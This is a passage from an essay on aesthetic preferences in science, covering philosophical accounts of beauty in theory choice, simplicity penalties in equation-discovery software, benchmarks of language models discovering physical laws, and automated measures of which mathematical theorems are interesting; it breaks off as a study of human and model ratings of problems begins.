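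The argument is valid, but it assumes that nature allows only symmetrical orbits. The only evidence for this may be that successful theories have so far had the same symmetry. Kuipers considers generalizing from past theories riskier than inferring a law from observations, so he regards beauty only as a "modest" signpost. Explaining an observed law that a rival theory can't should normally count for more than any difference in beauty.

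Kuipers also points out that this argument doesn't depend on the pleasure scientists take in a theory. Any property with a good enough record of success would count as evidence, whether or not anyone found it beautiful. He admits that this may be disenchanting, but it means a machine could use the same evidence without feeling anything.

### Preferences that do not seem to change

Kuipers proposes that McAllister's theory could be refuted by finding a property that accompanies increasingly successful theories in some field but that scientists don't come to find appealing. The Standard Model's reliance on unexplained constants may be such a property. Physicists have to measure about 20 of them because the model doesn't determine their values. The model has passed nearly every test for half a century, yet physicists still tend to regard these constants as a defect.

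Some preferences also seem to last through every change of fashion. Fu takes the idea that simplicity and unity are "historical constants" from Ulianov Montano, who has revised McAllister's model. McAllister can partly answer this, because he thinks that scientists may have good empirical grounds for wanting a high degree of simplicity, but that their idea of what counts as simple changes. The chemist John Dalton, for instance, expected elements to combine in the simplest ratios, so he gave water one hydrogen atom instead of two. That answer works less well for the Standard Model, because physicists haven't come to see its 20 unexplained constants as a kind of simplicity, despite its success.

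The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, explains the lasting preferences differently. He imagines a theory that agrees with Newton's law of gravity except that two solid gold spheres of a thousand tons each, less than a mile apart in otherwise empty space, attract each other by a different law. Nobody has observed such spheres, so this theory fits the evidence as well as Newton's does. There are infinitely many theories like it, and physicists reject them all without testing them. Maxwell concludes that physicists already assume nature contains no arbitrary exceptions of this sort, and that they could not do science without some such assumption.

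The gold-sphere theory is a problem for the aesthetic induction because it shares all the past successes of Newton's theory, so a rule based only on success can't distinguish them. Someone must first decide that "the same law everywhere" is a property worth tracking and that "the same law except for large gold spheres" is not, which takes some taste that wasn't learned from success.

Maxwell arranges the assumptions of physics in a hierarchy. Very general ones are at the top, such as that people can learn enough about their surroundings to act. The assumption that the universe has a single unified structure is lower, and specific ideas about that structure, such as that everything consists of particles, or of fields, are lower still. Physicists often revise the specific ideas but rarely the general ones, which would explain why some tastes change and others last. Maxwell also sees continuity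 across the revolutions that McAllister treats as breaks, because every revolution in theoretical physics has brought more unification. Newton, for example, explained Kepler's planetary orbits and Galileo's falling bodies with one theory.

The case of the gold spheres supports a weaker assumption than Maxwell wants, because physicists can rule out arbitrary exceptions without assuming that a single theory explains everything. His list of revolutions also omits failed attempts at unification, including Weyl's theory, Einstein's later work and minimal SU(5). And Maxwell argues that physicists should assume a unified universe because no rival assumption at that level has been as fruitful. This is an argument from past success, which brings him closer to McAllister than the gold spheres suggest.

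### Whether the taste is really aesthetic

Some philosophers doubt that beauty has much to do with how scientists choose theories. O'Loughlin and McCallum, in *The aesthetics of theory selection and the logics of art*, describe three positions. Scientists' aesthetic judgments may be truly aesthetic but irrelevant to choosing theories, they may actually be ordinary judgments about evidence and explanation, or they may be both truly aesthetic and relevant. Cain Todd defends the second position. He suspects that scientists who call a theory beautiful often mean that it does its job well.

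McAllister replies that scientists sometimes admire theories they reject. Erwin Schrödinger called Lamarck's theory of evolution beautiful but untenable, because it assumes that animals inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Einstein described one of his attempts at unification as "very beautiful but dubious". These examples show that calling a theory beautiful isn't the same as calling it true. They don't refute Todd, because "beautiful" could still refer to a merit that false theories can also have, such as explanatory power.

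O'Loughlin and McCallum think McAllister uses the word "aesthetic" too broadly. Einstein's preference for deterministic theories, for example, has little in common with a judgment about art. They also doubt that simplicity deserves so much attention, citing a study in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to describe proofs. The study found no relation between calling a proof simple and finding it beautiful. Mathematicians who found a proof beautiful did tend to call it "enlightening" or "insightful", which fits the idea that beauty is a sign of understanding. O'Loughlin and McCallum defend the third position, arguing that art critics and scientists both look for coherence and fertility and apply these criteria in similar ways.

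For an automated system, whether the preference predicts success matters more than what it is called. But if Todd is right that "elegant" partly means "explains a lot", a system that scores hypotheses for both explanatory power and elegance counts the same merit twice.

### Consistency as a learned preference

Fu's 2025 paper proposes consistency as the aesthetic property that McAllister could not find, one that does go with success. Fu reverses the usual slogan by arguing that ugliness leads to falsehood, because a theory that contradicts itself can't be true. Logic alone doesn't show that an inconsistent theory must be useless. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but logicians have developed systems in which this doesn't happen, and physicists have used inconsistent theories successfully. In Bohr's early model of the atom, for example, the electron circled the nucleus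 without losing energy, although the classical physics he used elsewhere in the model implied that it should radiate its energy away and spiral inwards.

Fu therefore argues from history. Inconsistent theories, such as Bohr's model, have been less successful than the consistent theories that replaced them, such as quantum mechanics. By induction, scientists should expect the same in future. Fu calls this an aesthetic meta-induction because it generalises about theories rather than directly about nature. Fu leaves open whether scientists acquired their taste for consistency in this way.

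But the comparison with successors is biased, because a theory usually replaces another by being more successful. Nearly any property that distinguishes the newer theory will therefore seem to be linked to success. A fairer test would compare rivals available at the same time. In 1913 Bohr's inconsistent model predicted the colours of light from hydrogen, while classical physics, which was consistent on this point, implied that atoms should collapse. A physicist who rejected inconsistent theories outright would have chosen the less successful one. Consistency may still be a good requirement for a final theory, but this example shows that it is risky to require it when deciding what to work on.

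### What the theory implies for other learners

McAllister wrote about communities of scientists, so applying his theory to machines is an inference. But the toy rule would work the same way in a computer program. The rule implies that the reliability of any learned taste depends on the quality of the feedback that formed it and on how closely new problems resemble old ones.

The score in the toy rule stood for success. Suppose it stood for approval instead, and reviewers approved of 90% of the theories with the property, whatever experiments later showed. The weight would settle at 0.9 even if every one of those theories failed. The rule would still be working correctly, but the weight would measure how often reviewers liked theories with the property.

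Missing results are a separate problem. A laboratory that tests only hypotheses that suit its taste can discover that a property it favours no longer predicts success, but not that it was wrong to neglect another. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans.

Applying a taste learned in one field to another has the same effect as a fall in the success rate. If a property has a weight of 0.94 from the first field but predicts success only 30% of the time in the second, the learner starts with the wrong weight and needs 12 results from the second field to bring it below 0.5. Without any results from the second field, the weight stays at 0.94.

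A machine could handle some of this better than scientists do, since it could keep a separate record for each field and report how much evidence supports each weight. A model that learns its taste from scientific writing starts without such records, because scientists seldom write down which successes and failures led them to admire a property, or when these happened. Such a model could start with the weight of 0.94 and no record that the last of the 20 successes was decades ago.

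## Equation-discovery programs and the preference for simple formulas

A machine's preference for simple theories is easiest to examine when programmers have expressed it as a number, as they have for decades in software that searches data for scientific laws. A long enough formula can fit almost any dataset, so the software needs a rule for deciding when a better fit justifies a longer formula.

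This kind of search is called symbolic regression. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as y = a + bx, and finds the values of a and b that fit the data best. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. A program usually represents each formula as a tree, in which operations such as + and × connect numbers and variables. In genetic programming, a common method, the program starts with random trees, keeps those that fit best, and makes new ones by changing an operation or swapping branches between trees. The number of possible trees grows so quickly with their size that no program can try all the large ones.

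### The price of a parameter

Parsimony usually enters as a penalty. A widely used version is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of adjustable parameters. RSS is the squared error, which adds up the squares of the differences between the formula's predictions and the data. A lower score is better. A closer fit reduces the first term, while each extra parameter adds ln n to the second. With 100 data points, a parameter costs about 4.6:

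| Parameters | Squared error | Fit term | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | −212.0 | 9.2 | −202.8 |
| 6 | 10 | −230.3 | 27.6 | −202.6 |
| 6 | 9.5 | −235.4 | 27.6 | −207.8 |

The two-parameter formula narrowly beats a six-parameter formula with an error of 10, but loses to one with an error of 9.5. With 1,000 points and the same average error per point, the six-parameter formula in the second row would instead win by about 155, because the fit term grows in proportion to n and the penalty only in proportion to ln n.

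The BIC can also be interpreted in terms of message length. One can send the data to a colleague by stating a formula and then listing the corrections that turn its predictions into the measurements. A formula that fits better needs smaller corrections, but its parameters also take up space. The precision of an estimated parameter typically improves with the square root of n, so with 100 points it is worth stating each parameter to about one part in ten, which takes 3.3 bits. The total length of the message is called the description length, and half the BIC approximates it, apart from a constant and a change of units. The two-parameter formula in the first row gives a message about a seventh of a bit shorter than the formula in the second row does.

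If two formulas were equally probable beforehand, half the difference in their BIC is also roughly the logarithm of the odds between them. The formula with an error of 9.5 is therefore about 12 times as probable as the two-parameter formula, which is only about 1.1 times as probable as the formula with an error of 10.

The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians designed for choosing formulas that predict well, adds a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln n. With that penalty, the six-parameter formula with an error of 10 scores better by about 10. The data are the same under both criteria, so someone has to decide what the formula is for before a program can determine which one is better.

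### Why a penalty helps even if nature is complicated

A penalty on complexity can be useful even without assuming, as some philosophers do, that simplicity is a sign of truth. A formula with many parameters can fit the noise in measurements. This overfitting makes its predictions of new data worse.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.1. In ordinary linear regression, each parameter estimated from n points adds about 0.1/n to the average squared error of new predictions, which is 0.001 for 100 points. Now suppose the true law contains a small term, and leaving it out would add 0.0005. With 100 points, the formula predicts better without the term. With 1,000 points, estimating the term adds only 0.0001, so the true formula predicts better.

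A simple formula can therefore succeed because data are scarce rather than because nature is simple. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* finds that a program can recover the formula that generated the data only if the noise is below a certain threshold. When there is more noise than that, no method can recover the formula, but choosing formulas by description length still gives the best predictions. A scientist with such noisy data has good reason to use the short formula for prediction but little reason to believe it is the true one.

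### Preferences set by hand

BACON, which Pat Langley developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, favoured simple laws through the order of its search. If two columns of numbers rose together, the program computed their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. It stopped when it found a column that stayed constant. These are its steps for the planets' distances from the sun, D, and their orbital periods, P, taking the Earth's values as 1:

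| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The last column shows Kepler's third law. BACON could find the law quickly because it is a short product of powers and the table contained only the two quantities it relates.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, builds in more of a physicist's taste. The program checks units, then trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries, such as an output that depends only on the difference between two variables. It also checks whether the formula splits into parts with no variables in common. Each check that succeeds makes the remaining problem smaller. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics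 lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. But physicists had chosen those equations for teaching, so the test favoured a program designed around physicists' preferences.

PySR, by Miles Cranmer, evolves formulas and reports the best one it has found at each level of complexity, so users can see how much complexity each gain in accuracy requires. *AI Descartes* (2021) lists the formulas that several programs returned for the planets' orbital periods. PySR's list starts with d, where d is the distance, continues with d/0.5553 and 0.06912d², and ends with a formula equivalent to √(0.1319d³), which is Kepler's third law solved for the period. AI Feynman also found the law, in the form 0.3652d√d, but its list included odd formulas such as 8.455d sin(√d/e^π).

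### What counts as one part

The two versions of Kepler's law show a weakness in any measure of simplicity, which is that the result depends on which operations are treated as basic. If each number, variable and operation counts as one part, AI Feynman's version has six parts. PySR's has five if cubing is a basic operation, but eight if the program has to write d³ as d × d × d.

Counting parameters is not a reliable way to measure a formula's simplicity. The formula y = sin(ax) has one parameter, but with a large enough value of a it can pass as close as you like to almost any set of points whose y-values lie between −1 and 1. The BIC would still penalize it less for complexity than a straight line, which has two parameters.

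Description length also depends on language. Maxwell's law of gravity with an exception for large gold spheres would be as short as Newton's in a language that had a single symbol for it. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, which becomes unimportant with enough data. But that amount can be hundreds of bits, and the first two formulas in the BIC example differ by a seventh of a bit.

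### A prior learned from Wikipedia

Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, let existing formulas set the price of each operation. They collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and counted the operations in them. They then chose a prior under which formulas would contain each operation about as often as Wikipedia's do, and would otherwise be as random as possible. The program adds the prior to the description length:

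description length = BIC/2 − ln(prior)

A formula that is ten times less probable under the prior receives an extra penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. At 100 data points, one extra parameter adds the same penalty, because half of ln 100 equals ln 10. An operation that people seldom write down therefore adds a large penalty even if it adds no parameters.

The program searches by changing one formula at a time. It may replace an operation, add a term or swap one block for another. It accepts any change that shortens the description. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes also accepts a change that lengthens the description.

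Guimerà and colleagues argue that using the BIC alone makes a program prone to "structural overfitting". So many long formulas have the same few parameters that some will fit the noise by luck, as the sine wave can. The prior penalizes choosing one of these formulas, which the BIC doesn't do. In their tests on artificial and real data, the program predicted unseen data more accurately than existing equation-discovery methods and other flexible statistical methods.

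They also applied it to a problem from the 1930s, the friction of turbulent fluid in rough pipes. *Roger Guimerà*, a profile by ICREA, the Catalan research institution that employs him, reports that the original approach came out as more plausible than all later proposals, including some from the past few years. A prior drawn from established formulas might favor an older style of formula, but the ranking also depended on fit to the measurements, so it doesn't show that inherited taste determined the result.

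This is inherited taste in an unusually literal form, and the inheritance is thin. The prior records how often people use each operation, but not how they arrange them or what the symbols mean. For pairs of stars in orbit around each other, the tables in *AI Descartes* show the Bayesian machine scientist returning this formula for the orbital period, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and d is the distance between them:

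4.302((d − 26.43m₁)^1.035 + d/(m₁m₂))m₂

The formula uses only common operations, but it adds terms whose units don't match. Under Kepler's third law, the orbital period of two stars is proportional to √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)), where d is the distance between them and m₁ and m₂ are their masses.

Wikipedia, like the published literature, leaves out most formulas that failed, so the frequency of an operation there can't show whether formulas that use it succeed more often. Guimerà and colleagues accept that every measure of complexity depends on assumptions. In their own list, they include squaring as a basic operation.

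### Telling discovery from recall

Language models inherit far more than the frequency of operations. Their training data includes textbooks, so a model that produces the right formula may have memorized it. *LLM-SR* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to write and improve formulas. On the Feynman equations, the system often reached a very low error in a single pass. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), Qwen3-32B recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly, which the paper interprets as a sign of recall.

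Researchers have therefore built tests around laws that no textbook contains in the same form. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 such problems. Of these, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. Newton's law of gravity, for example, normally gives the force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², but can be rearranged to give the distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as an unusual saturation effect in a chemical reaction.

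The best system solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems. On the problems with invented terms, the best scores ranged from about 10% in physics to 28% in materials science. These systems used small models that are now old, but *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports accuracies below 10% for the methods it compares on the same benchmark.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered an operation or a constant in 12 familiar laws, so that gravity might weaken with r^1.5 instead of r². Further changes made the laws harder. Each of the 108 resulting laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, a model chooses the inputs and receives the law's output directly. In the harder ones, it receives only the behaviour of a larger system, such as an orbiting body, and must infer the law. An answer counts as correct if its form is right, whatever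 the values of its constants.

GPT-5 solved 72.9% of the tasks in 2025, but only 29.9% of those with the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Access to a tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.3% to 16.1% but lowered GPT-5's to 69.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the tool to refine a formula that was good enough instead of looking for a better one, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

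The newest NewtonBench scores, from November 2026, are for smaller models. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, gave each model a running record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. The best of the three models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, solved 66.5% of the tasks without the record and 72.1% with it. Another, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis in 15.7% of its runs without the record and 9.5% with it.

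In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) tested newer and stronger models. They collected 118 problems from current research, with real data and published formulas, and built a simulator for each. Each simulator follows a hidden law that adds new terms to a published one, such as a formula for how earthquake shaking fades with distance. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the simulators, and the 14 models averaged about 12%. All the models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a medium setting, so these scores may understate what they can do.

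The study also tested whether models can identify their own best formulas. Huang and colleagues scored every formula a model tried on the real data, not just the one it submitted. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher on average than its submission, while the gap for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.03 to 0.04. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4-mini chose among the final formulas from several independent attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the best available fit by 4.5 percentage points but the chosen fit by less than 2.

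A good fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem were compared, the better-fitting one also scored higher on a checklist of scientific requirements only 54% of the time, counting tied scores as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

### A model that predicts orbits without one law of gravity

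A neural network can predict very well without learning any simple law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and their suns. It predicted the planets' movements almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to look for a formula behind its predictions for new solar systems.

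In Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance or the second mass. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, PySR recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

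The network had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for forces. A preference for one law that holds everywhere would have helped. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravity by building his laws of motion into a network, but those researchers had to know which laws to build in.

The formulas also show that a preference for simplicity can mislead. cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is short and has one parameter inside the cosines, so a program that counts parts will rate it as simple. Since the network's force predictions followed no single law, the penalty on complexity could only select a short formula for inconsistent predictions.

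### Laws unlike those in textbooks

Huang and colleagues' study provides evidence on whether a prior from textbooks helps with unfamiliar laws. They first asked the models to write down each published formula without seeing any data. All 14 models could recall the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. In the simulators, models recovered at least the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time on the familiar problems and 61% on the unfamiliar ones. But they recovered the whole law, including the new terms, only 12% to 13% of the time in both groups. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, every model found the published part and none found the rest.

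Familiarity seems to have helped the models early on, but not to recover complete laws. It didn't clearly hurt them either, since they didn't recover fewer complete laws on the familiar problems. But there are only 11 familiar problems, and if they were also easier in other ways, that could have hidden some harm from familiarity.

On the real data, models beat the best published formula on 12% of the familiar problems and 36% of the unfamiliar ones. One possible explanation is that models search less for a better formula when they remember an existing one. Another is that formulas become famous because they are hard to improve.

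Shojaee and colleagues found that rearranged equations were harder for the models than the originals, even when both had the same number of parts. A rearranged equation describes the same physics, so the models had learned, at least in part, to prefer the way textbooks write a law. Rearrangement doesn't remove recall entirely, because recognisable pieces of the original can survive, as *A-SR* (2026) points out.

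These benchmarks also favour textbook-like laws by design. NewtonBench uses laws that are a few changes away from real ones and were selected for scientific plausibility. Huang and colleagues used AI judges to choose each hidden law partly for its simplicity. A model biased towards simple variations on known physics will do well on such problems, but its success can't show that undiscovered laws of nature are also simple variations.

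*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) departs further from textbook physics. A model has to discover the unusual force laws of simulated worlds by placing particles and watching them move. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Muse-Glimmer-30B, the best of the three models on NewtonBench, passed only 3% of these problems at the first attempt, even with its record of hypotheses. Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 15%. The two benchmarks also differ in noise and scoring, so unfamiliar physics explains only part of the drop.

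Models can also improve on formulas that people chose. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that looks for formulas relating an AI model's performance to quantities such as its size and amount of training data. The agent's formulas predicted results beyond the range of the data more accurately than the established human formulas on every task.

Enough data can overcome a mistaken prior. In an invented example, the true formula is 1,000 times less probable under the prior than a familiar rival with the same number of parameters, but its average squared error is 5% lower. The prior makes the true formula's description length greater than the rival's by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Each data point reduces that gap by about 0.026, so the true formula has the shorter description after about 270 points. Collecting that many is easy in a simulator but hard in a laboratory if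 each point takes a month.

No amount of data helps if the program never proposes the true formula. Genetic programming can in principle reach any formula that its basic operations allow, but a language model might keep suggesting variations on what is in its training data. When Yu and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite consider four candidate formulas at a time instead of one, its accuracy on a set of chemistry problems rose from 74% to 79%. Raising the number to 16 made little further difference.

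Combining the two kinds of search has had mixed results. LaSR, one of the systems that Shojaee and colleagues tested, adds ideas from a language model to PySR's evolutionary search. LaSR's best score on invented laws in materials science was 28%, compared with 20% for LLM-SR, which uses a language model to write the formulas. But LaSR's best scores were lower than LLM-SR's on invented laws in biology (8% compared with 25%) and on rearranged textbook equations (13% compared with 32%).

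## Machine judgments of which theorems are interesting

A program that searches for laws of nature can compare its formulas with measurements, but one that explores pure mathematics has no such guide to what is worth keeping. It could list true statements forever, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, without producing anything a mathematician would read. Its designers therefore need a measure of which concepts and theorems are interesting. Interest overlaps with elegance but is broader, since a theorem can also be interesting because it is surprising, deep or useful.

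### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM (Automated Mathematician) started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 heuristics for deciding what to try next, according to Colton, Bundy and Walsh in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*. One heuristic rated a concept dull if several attempts turned up few examples of it. Another rated a concept more interesting if AM had reached it in more than one way. AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, the idea that one can make any even number from 4 upwards by adding two primes.

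Critics disputed how much of this AM had achieved by itself. Users could show interest in a concept by naming it, and 33 of the 43 heuristics for rating concepts only passed on interest from elsewhere. If Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to reach prime numbers, which have exactly two divisors. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance.

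Lenat (1983) thought that AM had succeeded partly because of a lucky choice of programming language. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and these often produced meaningful concepts because Lisp suits mathematics well. For example, making the two inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring. Similar changes to the heuristics mostly produced useless rules. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why AM worked.

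Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had more effect on mathematics. It proposes inequalities about graphs (sets of points joined by lines). It keeps a new inequality only if that inequality gives a tighter limit than every earlier one for at least one graph in its database. This rule selects conjectures that add information, regardless of how they look. By 2000, mathematicians had written more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures, though Fajtlowicz had chosen the concepts it worked with and removed the conjectures he could easily prove.

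Simon Colton's program HR combined several measures of interest, including novelty and the number of earlier concepts needed to build a new one. Users had to decide how much weight to give each measure. HR found 14 interesting sequences of whole numbers that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences. It also led to theorems, including one stating that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), which add up to 13, and both 3 and 13 are prime.

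### A measure found by search

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for a measure of interestingness. A language model wrote short programs that score a concept from features such as its number of examples and the way it was built. Each program guided an explorer, which had 60 seconds to combine definitions and make conjectures. The search kept the programs whose explorers found the most items on a list, and the language model wrote variations on those programs. In one version, called EvoAbstract, the language model also saved useful pieces of code to reuse.

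The table gives the average number of listed items that an explorer found in one run. Each run started either from zero, counting and equality, or from basic arithmetic.

| Measure of interest | From counting | From arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| HR's best rule, which prefers concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Equal mix of five HR rules | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o without feedback (average) | 5.3 | 6.5 |
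| Search without saved code | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Simplicity was the best of the hand-written rules, but the learned measures found more than twice as many items when starting from arithmetic. GPT-4o's unaided attempts were little better than chance, so the improvement came from the feedback.

This feedback was partly human. The explorer worked on its own, but the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. The learned measure is therefore another form of inherited taste. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select and test the scoring programs, so the results don't show that the measures would lead to interesting mathematics outside the textbook. Even the best measures overrated equality, which filled the explorer's theory with redundant statements.

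### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, started from choices that mathematicians had already made. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean, contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand. People single out some of them in three ways:

- Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as main results in the notes at the top of a file.
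- Curators link theorems from four lists, including a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- Notes beside 1,684 theorems call them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

The three selections have few theorems in common. Gangloff treats each group of people as an evaluator who scores a theorem with a weighted sum of 15 features:

interest = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅

Each f is a feature of the theorem, such as the size of its statement or its depth, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it rests on. Gangloff expresses each feature as a percentile among theorems in the same subfield. Each w is the weight the evaluator gives that feature, so the weights together describe the evaluator's taste.

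An invented example shows how taste changes a ranking. Theorem A scores 0.9 for depth and 0.4 for the length of its proof relative to its statement, while Theorem B scores 0.5 and 0.9. An evaluator that gives depth a weight of 2 and relative proof length a weight of 1 ranks A higher, by 2.2 to 1.9. Reversing the weights puts B ahead, by 2.3 to 1.7.

Gangloff fitted the weights to each group's choices and tested them on files left out of the fitting. Accuracy is the chance that the score ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, used each theorem's statement to rate from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider it.

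| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features scored 0.783 on marked results and the judge scored 0.759, but the comparison isn't fair because the features include facts about the proof, while the judge was given only the statement. When Gangloff gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it scored 0.761 on the marked results among them and the features scored 0.748, a difference within the margin of error. The judge is also a 2024 model that wasn't trained on these choices, so a newer one might do better.

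An accuracy of 0.783 is useful for ordering theorems but too low for picking out the best ones, because marked theorems make up only about 1.4% of the library. Filtering with a score of roughly this accuracy could keep 70% of the marked theorems and reject 70% of the rest, which would leave about 2,200 marked theorems among 70,000 others.

Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem barely improved these predictions. This is convenient for an automated system, which has to decide whether to keep a theorem before anyone has used it.

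### What the judge knows

Even with the proofs, the judge beat the features on the curated lists, by 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. The features describe only a theorem and what it builds on, so they can't include its reputation. They also don't record whether the theorem settled an old problem, which may explain part of the judge's lead.

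Gangloff argues that the judge isn't simply remembering famous statements. If it were, its lead should be larger on the lists of landmark theorems than on the undergraduate curriculum, but the lead was about the same on both. The judge also did no worse on papers that appeared after its release, where it had to identify which results the authors had stated in their introductions.

Knowing the canon helps predict what curators will add to a list. In a test on Mathlib's history, the judge was more accurate than the features at ranking the theorems that curators added later. But most of these were classical results that mathematicians had admired long before anyone added them to Mathlib. A new theorem has no reputation yet, so a system that has just proved one can't directly use knowledge of the canon to judge it.

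### Shared weights and individual taste

To find out how much the three groups' tastes overlap, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights, in effect an average. In the invented example, averaging gives both features a weight of 1.5 and ranks B above A, which the first evaluator would consider a mistake. If real evaluators differed this much, the shared weights would predict their choices badly.

The shared weights predicted marked results nearly as well as the group's own weights, with an accuracy of 0.758 compared with 0.783. Guessing would give 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91% of the improvement over guessing (0.258 out of 0.283). They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

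These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because each group helped to determine the average. A harder test is to fit the weights to one group and use them to predict another group's choices. By the same calculation, Gangloff's results then give 73% to 95%. That is still substantial agreement, but the groups may differ in real ways.

The features detected no difference in taste between subfields. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted that subfield's marked results slightly worse than weights fitted to the whole library, by 0.019, probably because they were fitted to fewer examples. Gangloff also found no advantage in using separate weights for each of about 30 categories of research papers.

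This is surprising, since the mathematician Timothy Gowers has contrasted the problem-solving culture of combinatorics with the theory-building of other areas. Subfields could still differ in ways the features miss. Using percentiles within each subfield also removes some differences, because an algebra proof counts as long only relative to other algebra proofs.

Individuals differ in small but stable ways. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors in half and estimated from each half how the author's choices departed from the average. The two halves agreed four to six times as well as random sets of papers from the same category.

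The shared weights favour theorems with proofs that are long relative to their statements. Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a sentence to state and took centuries to prove, is an extreme case. The weights also favour depth, novelty and proofs that draw on several subfields. But no single feature determines whether a theorem is interesting. A routine calculation can also have a short statement and a long proof, and Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is interesting even though its proof takes only a few lines.

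This taste is quite different from parsimony. The shared weights favour depth and, when the other features are equal, slightly favour larger statements, whereas HR's best rule preferred concepts that took few steps to build. The difference may come from the tasks. A program that builds concepts starting from counting first needs the elementary ones, which are only a few steps away, while someone choosing among 237,000 finished theorems is looking for those that took some work to reach.

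A test on Metamath, an older library, supports this explanation. Gangloff's shared weights, refitted to the five features that Metamath also has, predicted which of its theorems are on the list of 100 famous ones almost as accurately as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 compared with 0.778). But on results named in Metamath, though not after a person, the accuracy was 0.416, worse than guessing. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and mathematicians name them even though they are shallow.

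### How people and language models rate problems

Gangloff's study uses traces that mathematicians left in their work, whereas Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people directly. In *A Matter of Interest*, they had 63 online participants with experience of college mathematics rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

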